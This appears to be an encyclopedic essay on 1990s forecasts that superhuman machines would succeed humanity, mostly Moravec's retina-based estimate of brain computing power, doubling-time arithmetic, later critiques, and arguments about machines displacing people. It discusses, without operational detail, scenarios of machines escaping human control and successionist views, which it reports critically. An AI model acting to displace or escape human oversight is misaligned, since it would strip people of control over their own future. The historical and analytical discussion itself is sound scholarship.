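# Scenarios in which superhuman machines succeed humanity: the forecasts of the 1990s and their critics

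## The claim that machines will succeed humanity

In the 1990s a handful of computer scientists, roboticists and inventors forecast that computers would match the human brain within about thirty years. They expected machines more intelligent than any person to follow and to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. This change is called succession, whether or not people survive it. Some of the forecasters looked forward to it and others dreaded it. Critics, among them the political theorist Langdon Winner, read the scenarios as the vision of a small elite that is not accountable to the public.

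Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his forecast in the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote his main text on the subject, the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose companies worked on text scanning, music synthesizers and speech recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Kevin Warwick, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that intelligent machines would probably replace people, who might be unable to stop them. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the *Scientific American* article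 *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that they would.

The view that succession would be good, or that people should not resist it, is now called successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) used the word for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He considers these ideologies false and dangerous.

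### Successors, tools and altered people

A machine can outdo people at a task without succeeding humanity. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no influence beyond the board. It was a tool, since people chose its purpose and could switch it off. A successor would pursue its own purposes, and people would have to live with the results, much as animals now live with human decisions. Vinge made the same comparison, writing that a machine far above human intelligence would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. People still draw this distinction. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) begins with Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, exclaiming that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

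Machines could succeed humanity without humans dying out. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagined a long and comfortable retirement for the human race. Robot companies would do the work, taxes on them would pay everyone a pension, and human voters would keep writing the tax laws. Meanwhile, far more powerful minds would grow in space, out of the voters' reach, and Moravec thought Earth might need a planetary defence against them. People could live very well in this scenario, but they would no longer be the dominant intelligence beyond Earth.

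The line between succession and people altering themselves is harder to draw. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become "awake"; large networks might do so together with their users; the links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Only the first route leaves people out. People might also be uploaded, meaning that their minds would be copied into computers, if that is possible. Moravec toyed with the idea, suggesting that one version of a person might leave for space while a copy, psychologically adjusted to prefer staying, remained on Earth. Writers use the word "posthuman" for any being, machine or altered human, whose abilities go far beyond those of present people, and for the era in which such beings dominate.

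Minsky thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them" when asking whether machines would replace humanity. He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then parts of the brain and eventually all of it, and so turn themselves into machines. In his view, robots would inherit the earth, but "they will be our children". This overlooks whether the person concerned survives. Someone whose brain is replaced piece by piece may still be there to enjoy the result, but someone who dies and leaves the world to a separately built robot will not be, however closely it resembles them. Consent differs too, because altering oneself is mainly a decision about one's own life, while building a successor affects everybody. Self-alteration can still affect others. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that raising the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite".

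### Five claims

Arguments about succession tend to run several claims together. There are five, and a person who wants to defend them needs different evidence for each:

1. Computers reach hardware parity, the point at which a computer has as much processing power as researchers estimate a human brain to use.
2. Machines then match and exceed human ability.
3. These machines displace people as the dominant intelligence.
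4. This outcome is good, or at least acceptable.
5. The people building the machines are entitled to bring it about.

Hardware that matches the brain's power is not enough for a thinking machine, because someone still has to produce the software. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) therefore treated the brain's processing power, the date when hardware would match it, and the ways of creating the software as separate topics. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

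Superhuman ability does not displace anyone by itself. Moravec supposed that on Earth there would be "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage". Displacement needs a further mechanism, which might be force, economic competition, or a voluntary handover of decision-making power to AI systems.

Whether displacement would be good is a question about values, and the answer may depend on the form of succession. Kulveit describes how defenders often begin with the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and end up defending whatever form is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Even if the outcome would be good, that would not give anyone the right to impose it. Kulveit complains that people who argue for an AI successor often do not seriously discuss who has the right to decide, or whether the replacement should go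 ahead if people now living object.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. In 1863, for example, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would displace people but that people should destroy the machines first.

### From Butler to the singularity

Butler spent four years in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he obtained Charles Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived and wrote about it for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. The newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius.

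In the letter Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and was developing far faster than animals or plants. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He raised the question of what creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He suggested that people might benefit from the change. They would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would have reason to treat them kindly, since the machines would need human help with feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler called the outcome simply a question of time, but then demanded "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if anyone called this impossible, it would only prove that human servitude had already begun.

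The letter also touches on courtship between steam engines, so it is hard to say how seriously he meant any of it. The combination of views is still coherent.

Butler did not explain how a machine might become cleverer than its makers. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, offered an explanation a century later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would not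 need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

By definition, such a machine would be a better designer than any human, but the definition does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Without knowing both, one cannot tell whether machine intelligence would increase explosively or slowly.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually omit this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton,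 told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Vinge adopted Good's argument but dropped the assumption that the machine would be docile. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in similar terms in the 1950s about accelerating technical progress in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

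### Computing speed and doubling time

Vinge based that range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Moravec, prompted by practical experience, went further and quantified that improvement. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, although his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing.

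In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) explained that a computer works through a long series of very simple instructions, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An Apple laptop that cost $1,600 in 1999 ran at somewhat more than 500 MIPS, while he estimated the human brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

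Engineers now use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, more often than MIPS. A floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Comparing a forecast in MIPS with a present-day machine in FLOP/s requires a rough conversion, because many instructions only move data or compare values, while one instruction on a modern chip can start many floating-point operations at once.

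A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024, so a thousandfold gain takes about twenty years at the post-war rate and about ten at the rate of the late 1990s.

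Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997 on a logarithmic scale, with each major step up the axis representing a thousandfold increase. On an ordinary graph, the early decades would have been almost impossible to read because their values were so small compared with later ones. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moravec's line curved upwards, which meant that the doubling time had been shrinking.

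Forecasts of this sort are not very sensitive to errors about how much computing the brain needs. If it needs ten times as much as assumed, hardware has to double between three and four more times, which delays parity by a little over three years at a 12-month doubling time and by less than seven at a two-year one. An error about the doubling time matters more, because a doubling time of two years instead of one makes the remaining wait twice as long. The price of the machine matters too. Moravec did not expect anyone to tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do, so he based his date on when sufficient power would be available for about $1,000.

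### Which evidence bears on which claim

Extrapolating from the speed and price of computers, combined with an estimate of how much computation the brain does, provides direct evidence about hardware parity. Hardware parity is also the easiest part of the claim to check, because anyone can compare the forecast dates with the machines built since. The same extrapolation is much weaker evidence that machines will match and exceed human ability, which also depends on software. The record of what AI systems have done and theoretical arguments like Good's matter more for judging that claim.

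The case that machines would displace people rests mainly on theory, because nobody has observed a succession. Vinge, for example, argues that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid such machines. Events can still strengthen or weaken the premises, for instance by showing how readily people hand over decisions once a machine can make them more cheaply.

No measurement can show that displacement would be good. Researchers can use close reading to find out what the forecasters assumed about the worth of human beings, and fieldwork and interviews to learn who welcomes succession today and why. Opinion surveys show how many other people agree, though a majority can be wrong about what is good. Surveys are more relevant to whether the builders are entitled to proceed, because that depends partly on everyone else's consent. Public records also bear on that question because they document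 who makes the decisions and who can overrule them. They are evidence about political accountability, the ability of those affected by a decision to question, change or remove the people who make it. Winner's criticism concerns accountability, so a forecaster could not answer it by getting the dates right.

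## Forecasts from computing power

The forecasters of the 1990s could quantify only one of their claims, that computer hardware would match the human brain. Moravec made the most detailed attempt in a paper published in the *Journal of Transhumanism* in March 1998. He needed three figures: the computing speed that would match a human brain, the speed of an affordable computer at the time, and how long that speed took to double. The last two were available from the computer industry, but the first was harder to find because a brain does not execute instructions.

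### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do its work. The retina detects edges and movement as well as light, and robot vision programs detect edges and movement in video images. The number of instructions such a program uses can therefore be used to express the retina's work in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and the result can be scaled up to the whole brain.

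About a million nerve fibres lead out of the human retina, and each carries signals about one small patch of the image. Moravec counted each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is by his estimate about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The rest is multiplication:

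- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his long experience of writing vision programs, but it was only approximate. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) put it at a few hundred, which could easily double or triple the total.

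The second multiplication is much less certain than the first because it assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation" in the 2000 article and said it would have to serve until something better emerged. In *Rise of the Robots*, he compared weights instead of volumes. He counted only the tenth of a millimetre of the retina that processes the image, which weighs about 0.02 grams. The brain is 75,000 times heavier, which again gave him 100 million MIPS after rounding.

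According to the 1998 paper, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by this ratio of 1,000, rather than by size, would put the brain's requirement at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate. This figure is probably too low, since many cells in the retina only sense light, while a neuron elsewhere may have thousands of connections. But Moravec had no independent way of telling whether size or number of cells was the right measure.

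Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell.

Writing such a program requires knowing what the group of neurons does. Researchers knew this for the retina, but Bostrom pointed out that they did not know it for the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of the higher-level processing. He thought they might have to build a whole brain neuron by neuron before they could find the shortcuts, in which case the savings would come only after human-level AI existed. Moravec's figure is therefore best read as the computing power needed by somebody who already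 understands the brain well, and as too low for somebody still trying to understand it.

### Memory and chess as checks

One of Moravec's two checks on his estimate concerned memory. Most of the brain's memory seems to lie in the synapses, the connections between neurons, which he estimated at 100 trillion. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS.

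Throughout their history, computers had kept a ratio of roughly one byte of memory to each calculation per second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes of memory and did a million calculations per second, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion of each. Moravec attributed this pattern to what customers would tolerate. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast in 1984, but a later model with the same speed and four megabytes was intolerably slow when it ran programs large enough to fill its memory.

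The close match between brains and computers adds little support. The figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and how long Macintosh owners were willing to wait is not evidence about nervous tissue. Moravec acknowledged that machines built for other purposes depart from the ratio in both directions. Audio processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, and automatic data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS.

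Moravec's other check came from chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed 3.2 million MIPS to match it. Moravec rounded this to 3 million, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brainpower to the strange problems of chess with 1/30 efficiency. If so, the near-equality of Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the retina calculation.

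However, nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 is Deep Blue's speed divided by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. If he had put the brain at 10^17 instructions per second, the fraction would have been about 1/30,000, and he could have called that plausible too. In the same paper, he put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of what he thought the brain could do.

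A player like Kasparov, who relies on recognising patterns, may need much less computation than a machine that searches 200 million positions a second, so equal results at chess do not imply equal computing power. The estimate of the brain's computing power therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence from the retina.

### What $1,000 would buy

The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could run at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. He set his date in the 2020s rather than around 2008 because he wanted the machine to cost only about $1,000, so that it would be cheaper than a human.

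Moravec extended his curve of computing power per dollar to find out when $1,000 would buy enough. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots about 150 machines, using figures for 1987 to 1994 from a computer architecture class at New York University. By his account, computing power for a given price rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two.

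The economist William Nordhaus checked this history in *The Progress of Computing* (2002). He wrote that Moravec's work had inspired his study, but that Moravec had documented his data poorly and some of it was inaccurate. Nordhaus went back to original sources and gathered figures for 187 devices, including 20 from before the Second World War. He found that computer power grew perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, whereas Moravec had claimed a thousandfold gain in forty of those years. From 1940 to 2002 it grew by close to 50 per cent a year, with a relative slowdown between 1960 and 1980 and an acceleration to around 80 per cent a year after 1990. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus extended the data to 253 devices and again found a major break in the trend around the war.

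These corrections weaken Moravec's claim that progress accelerated smoothly over a century. They affect his forecast less, because it depends on the recent rate. Growth of 80 per cent a year means a doubling about every 14 months, close to the 12 months he reported, while growth of 50 per cent means a doubling about every 20 months.

Nordhaus also objected to MIPS as a unit. An instruction may be an easy addition or a slow division, and it may work on short numbers or long ones, so counting instructions does not measure how much useful work a computer does. He compared it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. For early machines, Moravec had used a formula that combined memory size, the length of the numbers handled, and the times taken to add and multiply, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. This is reasonable for an adding machine but leaves out many of a modern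 computer's operations. Comparisons across a century are therefore rough, though an error by a factor of two or three makes little difference on a scale that spans many successive thousandfold increases.

The bigger risk was that growth would stop. Experienced engineers had written articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limits, and similar articles appeared in 1996. The concerns were that transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak out of them, that wiring would crowd out the components and that a new factory would cost a billion dollars. Moravec replied that the industry had overcome the earlier problems with solutions already in research laboratories. He expected this to happen again and hoped the solution would be quantum dots, experimental switches that work better as they get smaller.

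Bostrom was more cautious, and thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. After that, he believed, forecasters would have to examine what was physically possible, which would not tell them when anyone would build it.

### Working out the date

By 1998, according to Moravec, an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to run on. The target of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times as much. Since 2 multiplied by itself 17.6 times gives about 200,000, computers had to double in power 17.6 times:

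- With a doubling every 12 months, this takes 17.6 years and ends in 2015.
- With a doubling every 18 months, it takes 26.4 years and ends in 2024.
- With a doubling every 24 months, it takes 35.2 years and ends in 2033.

Moravec predicted that home computers would have the power to match the brain before 2030, and in the same paper he wrote that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". But he had just described the present rate as a doubling every 12 months, and at that rate the machines would arrive in 2015.

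The price condition explains only a little of the difference. The Apple laptop Moravec described in 1999 offered a little over 300 MIPS for $1,000, and using it as the starting point moves the date to about 2017. His outlook for the chip industry may explain more. He expected existing techniques to yield chips with over 100,000 MIPS after another decade, 200 times the power of 1998, which implies a doubling about every 16 months. At that pace, parity would come in about 2021. At Nordhaus's long-run average growth of 50 per cent a year, it would come in 2028. The published forecast was thus more cautious than Moravec's headline rate implied, and it fits the longer record better.

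Moravec's later estimates varied. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that a typical personal computer would have to become at least a million times more powerful, which takes 20 doublings. He reported that power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, yet estimated that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A year later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he estimated two or three decades for the same millionfold gap. He was still giving 20 or 30 years in 2009, as Grace (2015) noted.

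### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Vinge

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed from its connections. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described a hundred trillion connections computing at the same time and put the whole brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. That is 200 calculations per second for each connection, and the total is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to reach this speed in about twenty years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had given a similar date, about 2020.

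Kurzweil thus required far more computing power than Moravec but did not set a later date. Reaching his target from 500 MIPS in 1998 takes 25.3 doublings, so computing power would have to double every ten or eleven months to reach it by 2020. His forecast therefore depended on the doubling time continuing to shrink. In *Q&A*, an interview he conducted with himself, he later lowered the requirement to about 10^14 calculations per second, with a range up to 10^16 to be conservative.

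Bostrom used a range from the start, with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron, and multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He gave the result as 10^17 operations per second, though the product is 2.5 × 10^17.

Bostrom's dates are earlier than Moravec's because he asked when the best supercomputer would be fast enough, whatever it cost. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He calculated that if speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one in 2015 or 2024. The 2015 and 2024 dates fit the unrounded upper figure of 2.5 × 10^17. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

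Nick Bostrom called his paper a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which many readers might take for a prediction. In a 2008 postscript he explained that one could also make a case against, and that he saw less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033.

The table applies the same doubling times to each estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from 500 MIPS at the beginning of 1998, to show how much each assumption matters. It treats an instruction, a calculation and an operation as equal, which is only roughly true.

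| Brain estimate, per second | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 | 17.6 | 2015 | 2024 | 2033 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 | 25.3 | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |
| Bostrom's upper figure: 10^17 | 27.6 | 2025 | 2039 | 2053 |

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, so reaching it takes 7.6 more doublings. That adds less than eight years if computing power doubles every 12 months and about fifteen if it doubles every 24. The slower rate alone delays even Moravec's lower target by almost eighteen years. Someone who thinks Moravec's retina calculation gives a figure 200 times too low can therefore still expect machines to match the brain in the first half of the twenty-first century, as long as the doubling continues. However, a larger brain estimate requires the past trend to continue for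 longer, which is less certain.

Vinge did not make his own estimate of the brain's computing power. His range of 2005 to 2030 was for superhuman intelligence itself, a stronger claim than hardware parity in the same years. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly revised version of his essay, Vinge (1993) explained that he had added calendar dates to his forecast of "the next thirty years" because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated the range and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future.

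The broad agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them drew on Moravec and an error in his work could have spread to them. Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec. The source list for one of Kurzweil's later charts of computing power, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, includes Moravec's data on computers. Vinge cited a workshop where most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate.

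### The objection that neurons compute more

The workshop, titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", took place in August 1992 at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most participants believed that machines could think, but they disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. According to Vinge, the majority agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power.

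Another minority suspected that a single neuron might compute far more than people generally believed. If so, Vinge wrote, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. The two minorities' estimates therefore differed by a factor of ten million.

A factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings. At one doubling a year, computers would still catch up with the brain by 2025, and at one every two years they would need until almost 2060. Vinge, however, thought that with a gap this large people might never see a singularity. Progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further improvements required. Exponential growth can make up for a large underestimate of the brain's power only if that growth does not itself depend on machines becoming more intelligent.

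Bostrom considered a milder version of the objection. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of the signals it receives, and a simulation that included this timing would need about ten times as much computing power. He thought his other assumptions were too high, so he did not raise his estimate.

Some critics held that no amount of ordinary computing could match the human mind. Bostrom mentions the proposal by Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain relies on quantum effects inside its cells, but sets it aside as implausible. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec named two assumptions behind his forecast: that mind arises entirely from physical law, and that a computer can simulate physical law. He saw no good scientific evidence against either, though he allowed that brilliant people could disagree. If either assumption is false, the retina calculation may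 still give a date for a fast computer, but it can't be used to predict when machines will be intelligent.

### The objection that hardware does not supply software

Kurzweil acknowledged that software was the more controversial part of the forecast, and the history of AI gave good reason to doubt it. Researchers had promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and computers had become vastly more powerful, but robots in the late 1990s still behaved more like insects than people.

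Moravec answered that AI researchers had never received the benefit of the faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funders had bought the field some of the largest machines of the day in its early years, but then its budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traced the decline through the price of the computers:

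| Period | Typical price of a computer for AI research |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 |

Each new generation of machines was cheaper than the last but hardly any faster. By 1990 a low-end personal computer supplied 1 MIPS for $1,000, and nobody needed a cheaper one. From then on, improvements in technology made machines faster instead, and the power available to individual programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. With this extra power, an experimental vehicle drove from Washington to San Diego in 1995, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the time. Its navigation system was built around a 25-MIPS laptop. In 1996 a theorem-proving program running on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

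Chess was the main exception to the stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess programs improved throughout the period. In forty years they went from hopeless beginner to world champion. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could examine.

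In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. He thought its major flaw was that Moravec did not anticipate and answer possible objections. Hanson's first objection concerned this account of the stall.

In Moravec's own history, disappointing software helped to cause the shortage of hardware, which is one weakness in his explanation of the stall. Funders lost interest partly because the first reasoning and translation programs had performed poorly, while weapons laboratories, which could show results, kept buying new supercomputers. Moravec also admitted that habit had played a part, along with a lingering belief that the early machines ought to have been powerful enough. The stall is consistent with his explanation, but it does not show how far the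 programs of the 1970s would have got on faster machines. Chess does not settle the matter, because examining more positions in chess reliably produces better moves, and many other problems are not like that.

Moravec's evidence from computer vision covers a wider range of tasks. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 it could track complex grey patches, and with 100 it could follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of space, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. This suggests that programmers found ways to use each increase in power. But the series ends at 10,000 MIPS, so he had no examples for the remaining 10,000-fold increase to his estimate for the brain.

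Neither Moravec nor Bostrom expected people to write all the software by hand. Moravec observed that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. He concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. Robot programs were developing similarly, acquiring most of their content from examples once they grew to tens of millions of bytes. Robots would have an advantage over animals, since one large computer could do the learning and millions of robots could receive copies of the result.

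Bostrom supported the same idea with experiments on the brain. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, it became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. If one piece of cortex can take over the work of another, evolution has probably not built a separate, complicated program into each, and perhaps only two or three learning rules produce most of what the brain can do. Researchers would then have to discover those rules and a suitable starting structure, give a system cameras and microphones, and let it learn.

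This makes the software problem smaller but does not show when it would be solved. Bostrom suggested that neuroscientists might know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012, but called this "a wild guess". Unlike his forecast for computer speed, it did not extend an existing trend. In a 2000 postscript, he reported that hardware was somewhat ahead of schedule and that progress in software was harder to quantify.

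### The later date for humanlike robots

Moravec gave separate dates for the hardware and for the machines that would use it. He expected cheap computers to reach hardware parity in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human being by 2040. His 1998 paper suggests a similar or slightly later date. In it, he compared the growing abilities of computers to a flood that had drowned arithmetic long ago and was now reaching chess. He thought it would cover the highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, within another half century.

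Moravec therefore allowed ten to twenty years for turning adequate hardware into a humanlike robot. He expected most of the development to happen earlier, as companies sold a series of simpler robots that needed only a fraction of the brain's computing power and used the income to build better ones. He based the interval on a judgement about how quickly the industry would grow and its engineers would learn, not on the retina calculation or the cost curve, and he had much less data for it than for the price of computers.

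He said that if greater computing power did not lead to human-level abilities, people would eventually find particular animal or human skills that robots could not master even with enough power to match the whole brain. Such a finding would prove him wrong, and researchers would then have to identify what brains have and computers lack. Nobody could run this test in 1999, when by his estimate a personal computer could outperform certain insects but not a goldfish.

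## Arguments that superhuman machines would displace people

Computers as powerful as the human brain would not displace people by themselves. Companies and armies would have to use capable machines in place of people, and people would then have to lose the means of directing those machines. A forecaster must also explain why nobody would stop the process while that was still possible. Moravec expected this to happen through the economy over about a century. Vinge expected a much faster change, starting when machines began to design better machines.

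### Machines that can do every job

Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described four generations of "universal" robots, each lasting about a decade. A universal robot would do many jobs by running different programs. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, compared it to a Nintendo console, which plays whatever game the owner plugs in. Moravec raised his estimates of the robots' computing power in *Rise of the Robots* (1999).

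| Generation | Dates | Comparable animal | MIPS, 1993 estimate | MIPS, 1999 estimate | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Lizard | 1,000 | 5,000 | Moves around and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Mouse | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | 1 million | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | 3 million | 100 million | Reasons |

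In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained the differences between robot generations with the example of a robot cooking beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow while chopping, it will keep doing so until the owner moves it or the manufacturer supplies a better program. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each way has a numerical weight that determines how readily the robot chooses it. One set of programs raises the weights of recent choices when a task goes well. Another lowers them after a collision, so a robot that keeps banging its elbow eventually switches to the other hand.

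A third-generation robot makes its mistakes only in simulation. It cooks a dish many times in a model of the kitchen, adjusting its weights as it goes, and then gets the real meal right at the first attempt. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program, which works on the simulator's orderly descriptions instead of raw camera images. An owner could give such a robot an aim as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and leave it to work out the steps.

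Moravec called the parallel with evolution loose, and it does not explain why each stage should take engineers ten years. His computing figure for the fourth generation rose more than thirtyfold between 1993 and 1999, but he kept its date at about 2040. He had also become more optimistic about how quickly computers were improving, but the date does not seem to have depended closely on the computing figures.

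Other critics doubted that a computer could have a mind. Vinge cited two of them, Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and accepted that there might never be a singularity if either was right. Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

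The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that a mathematician can still see that this statement is true. He concluded that mathematical insight involves something no computer program can reproduce.

Minsky thought that every supposed proof that machines cannot think assumed what it set out to prove, "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He believed that thinking has many ingredients and that researchers could add, one by one, the dozens or hundreds that existing machines lacked. The charge of circularity does not adequately answer Searle, who attributed understanding to the biology of the brain and not to a spark. A more direct reply is that the man in Searle's room is only one part of the system, and that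 the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he does not. Critics of Penrose point out that the mathematician can be sure of the unproved statement only if he knows that the rules are consistent, and people have no such guarantee about their own reasoning.

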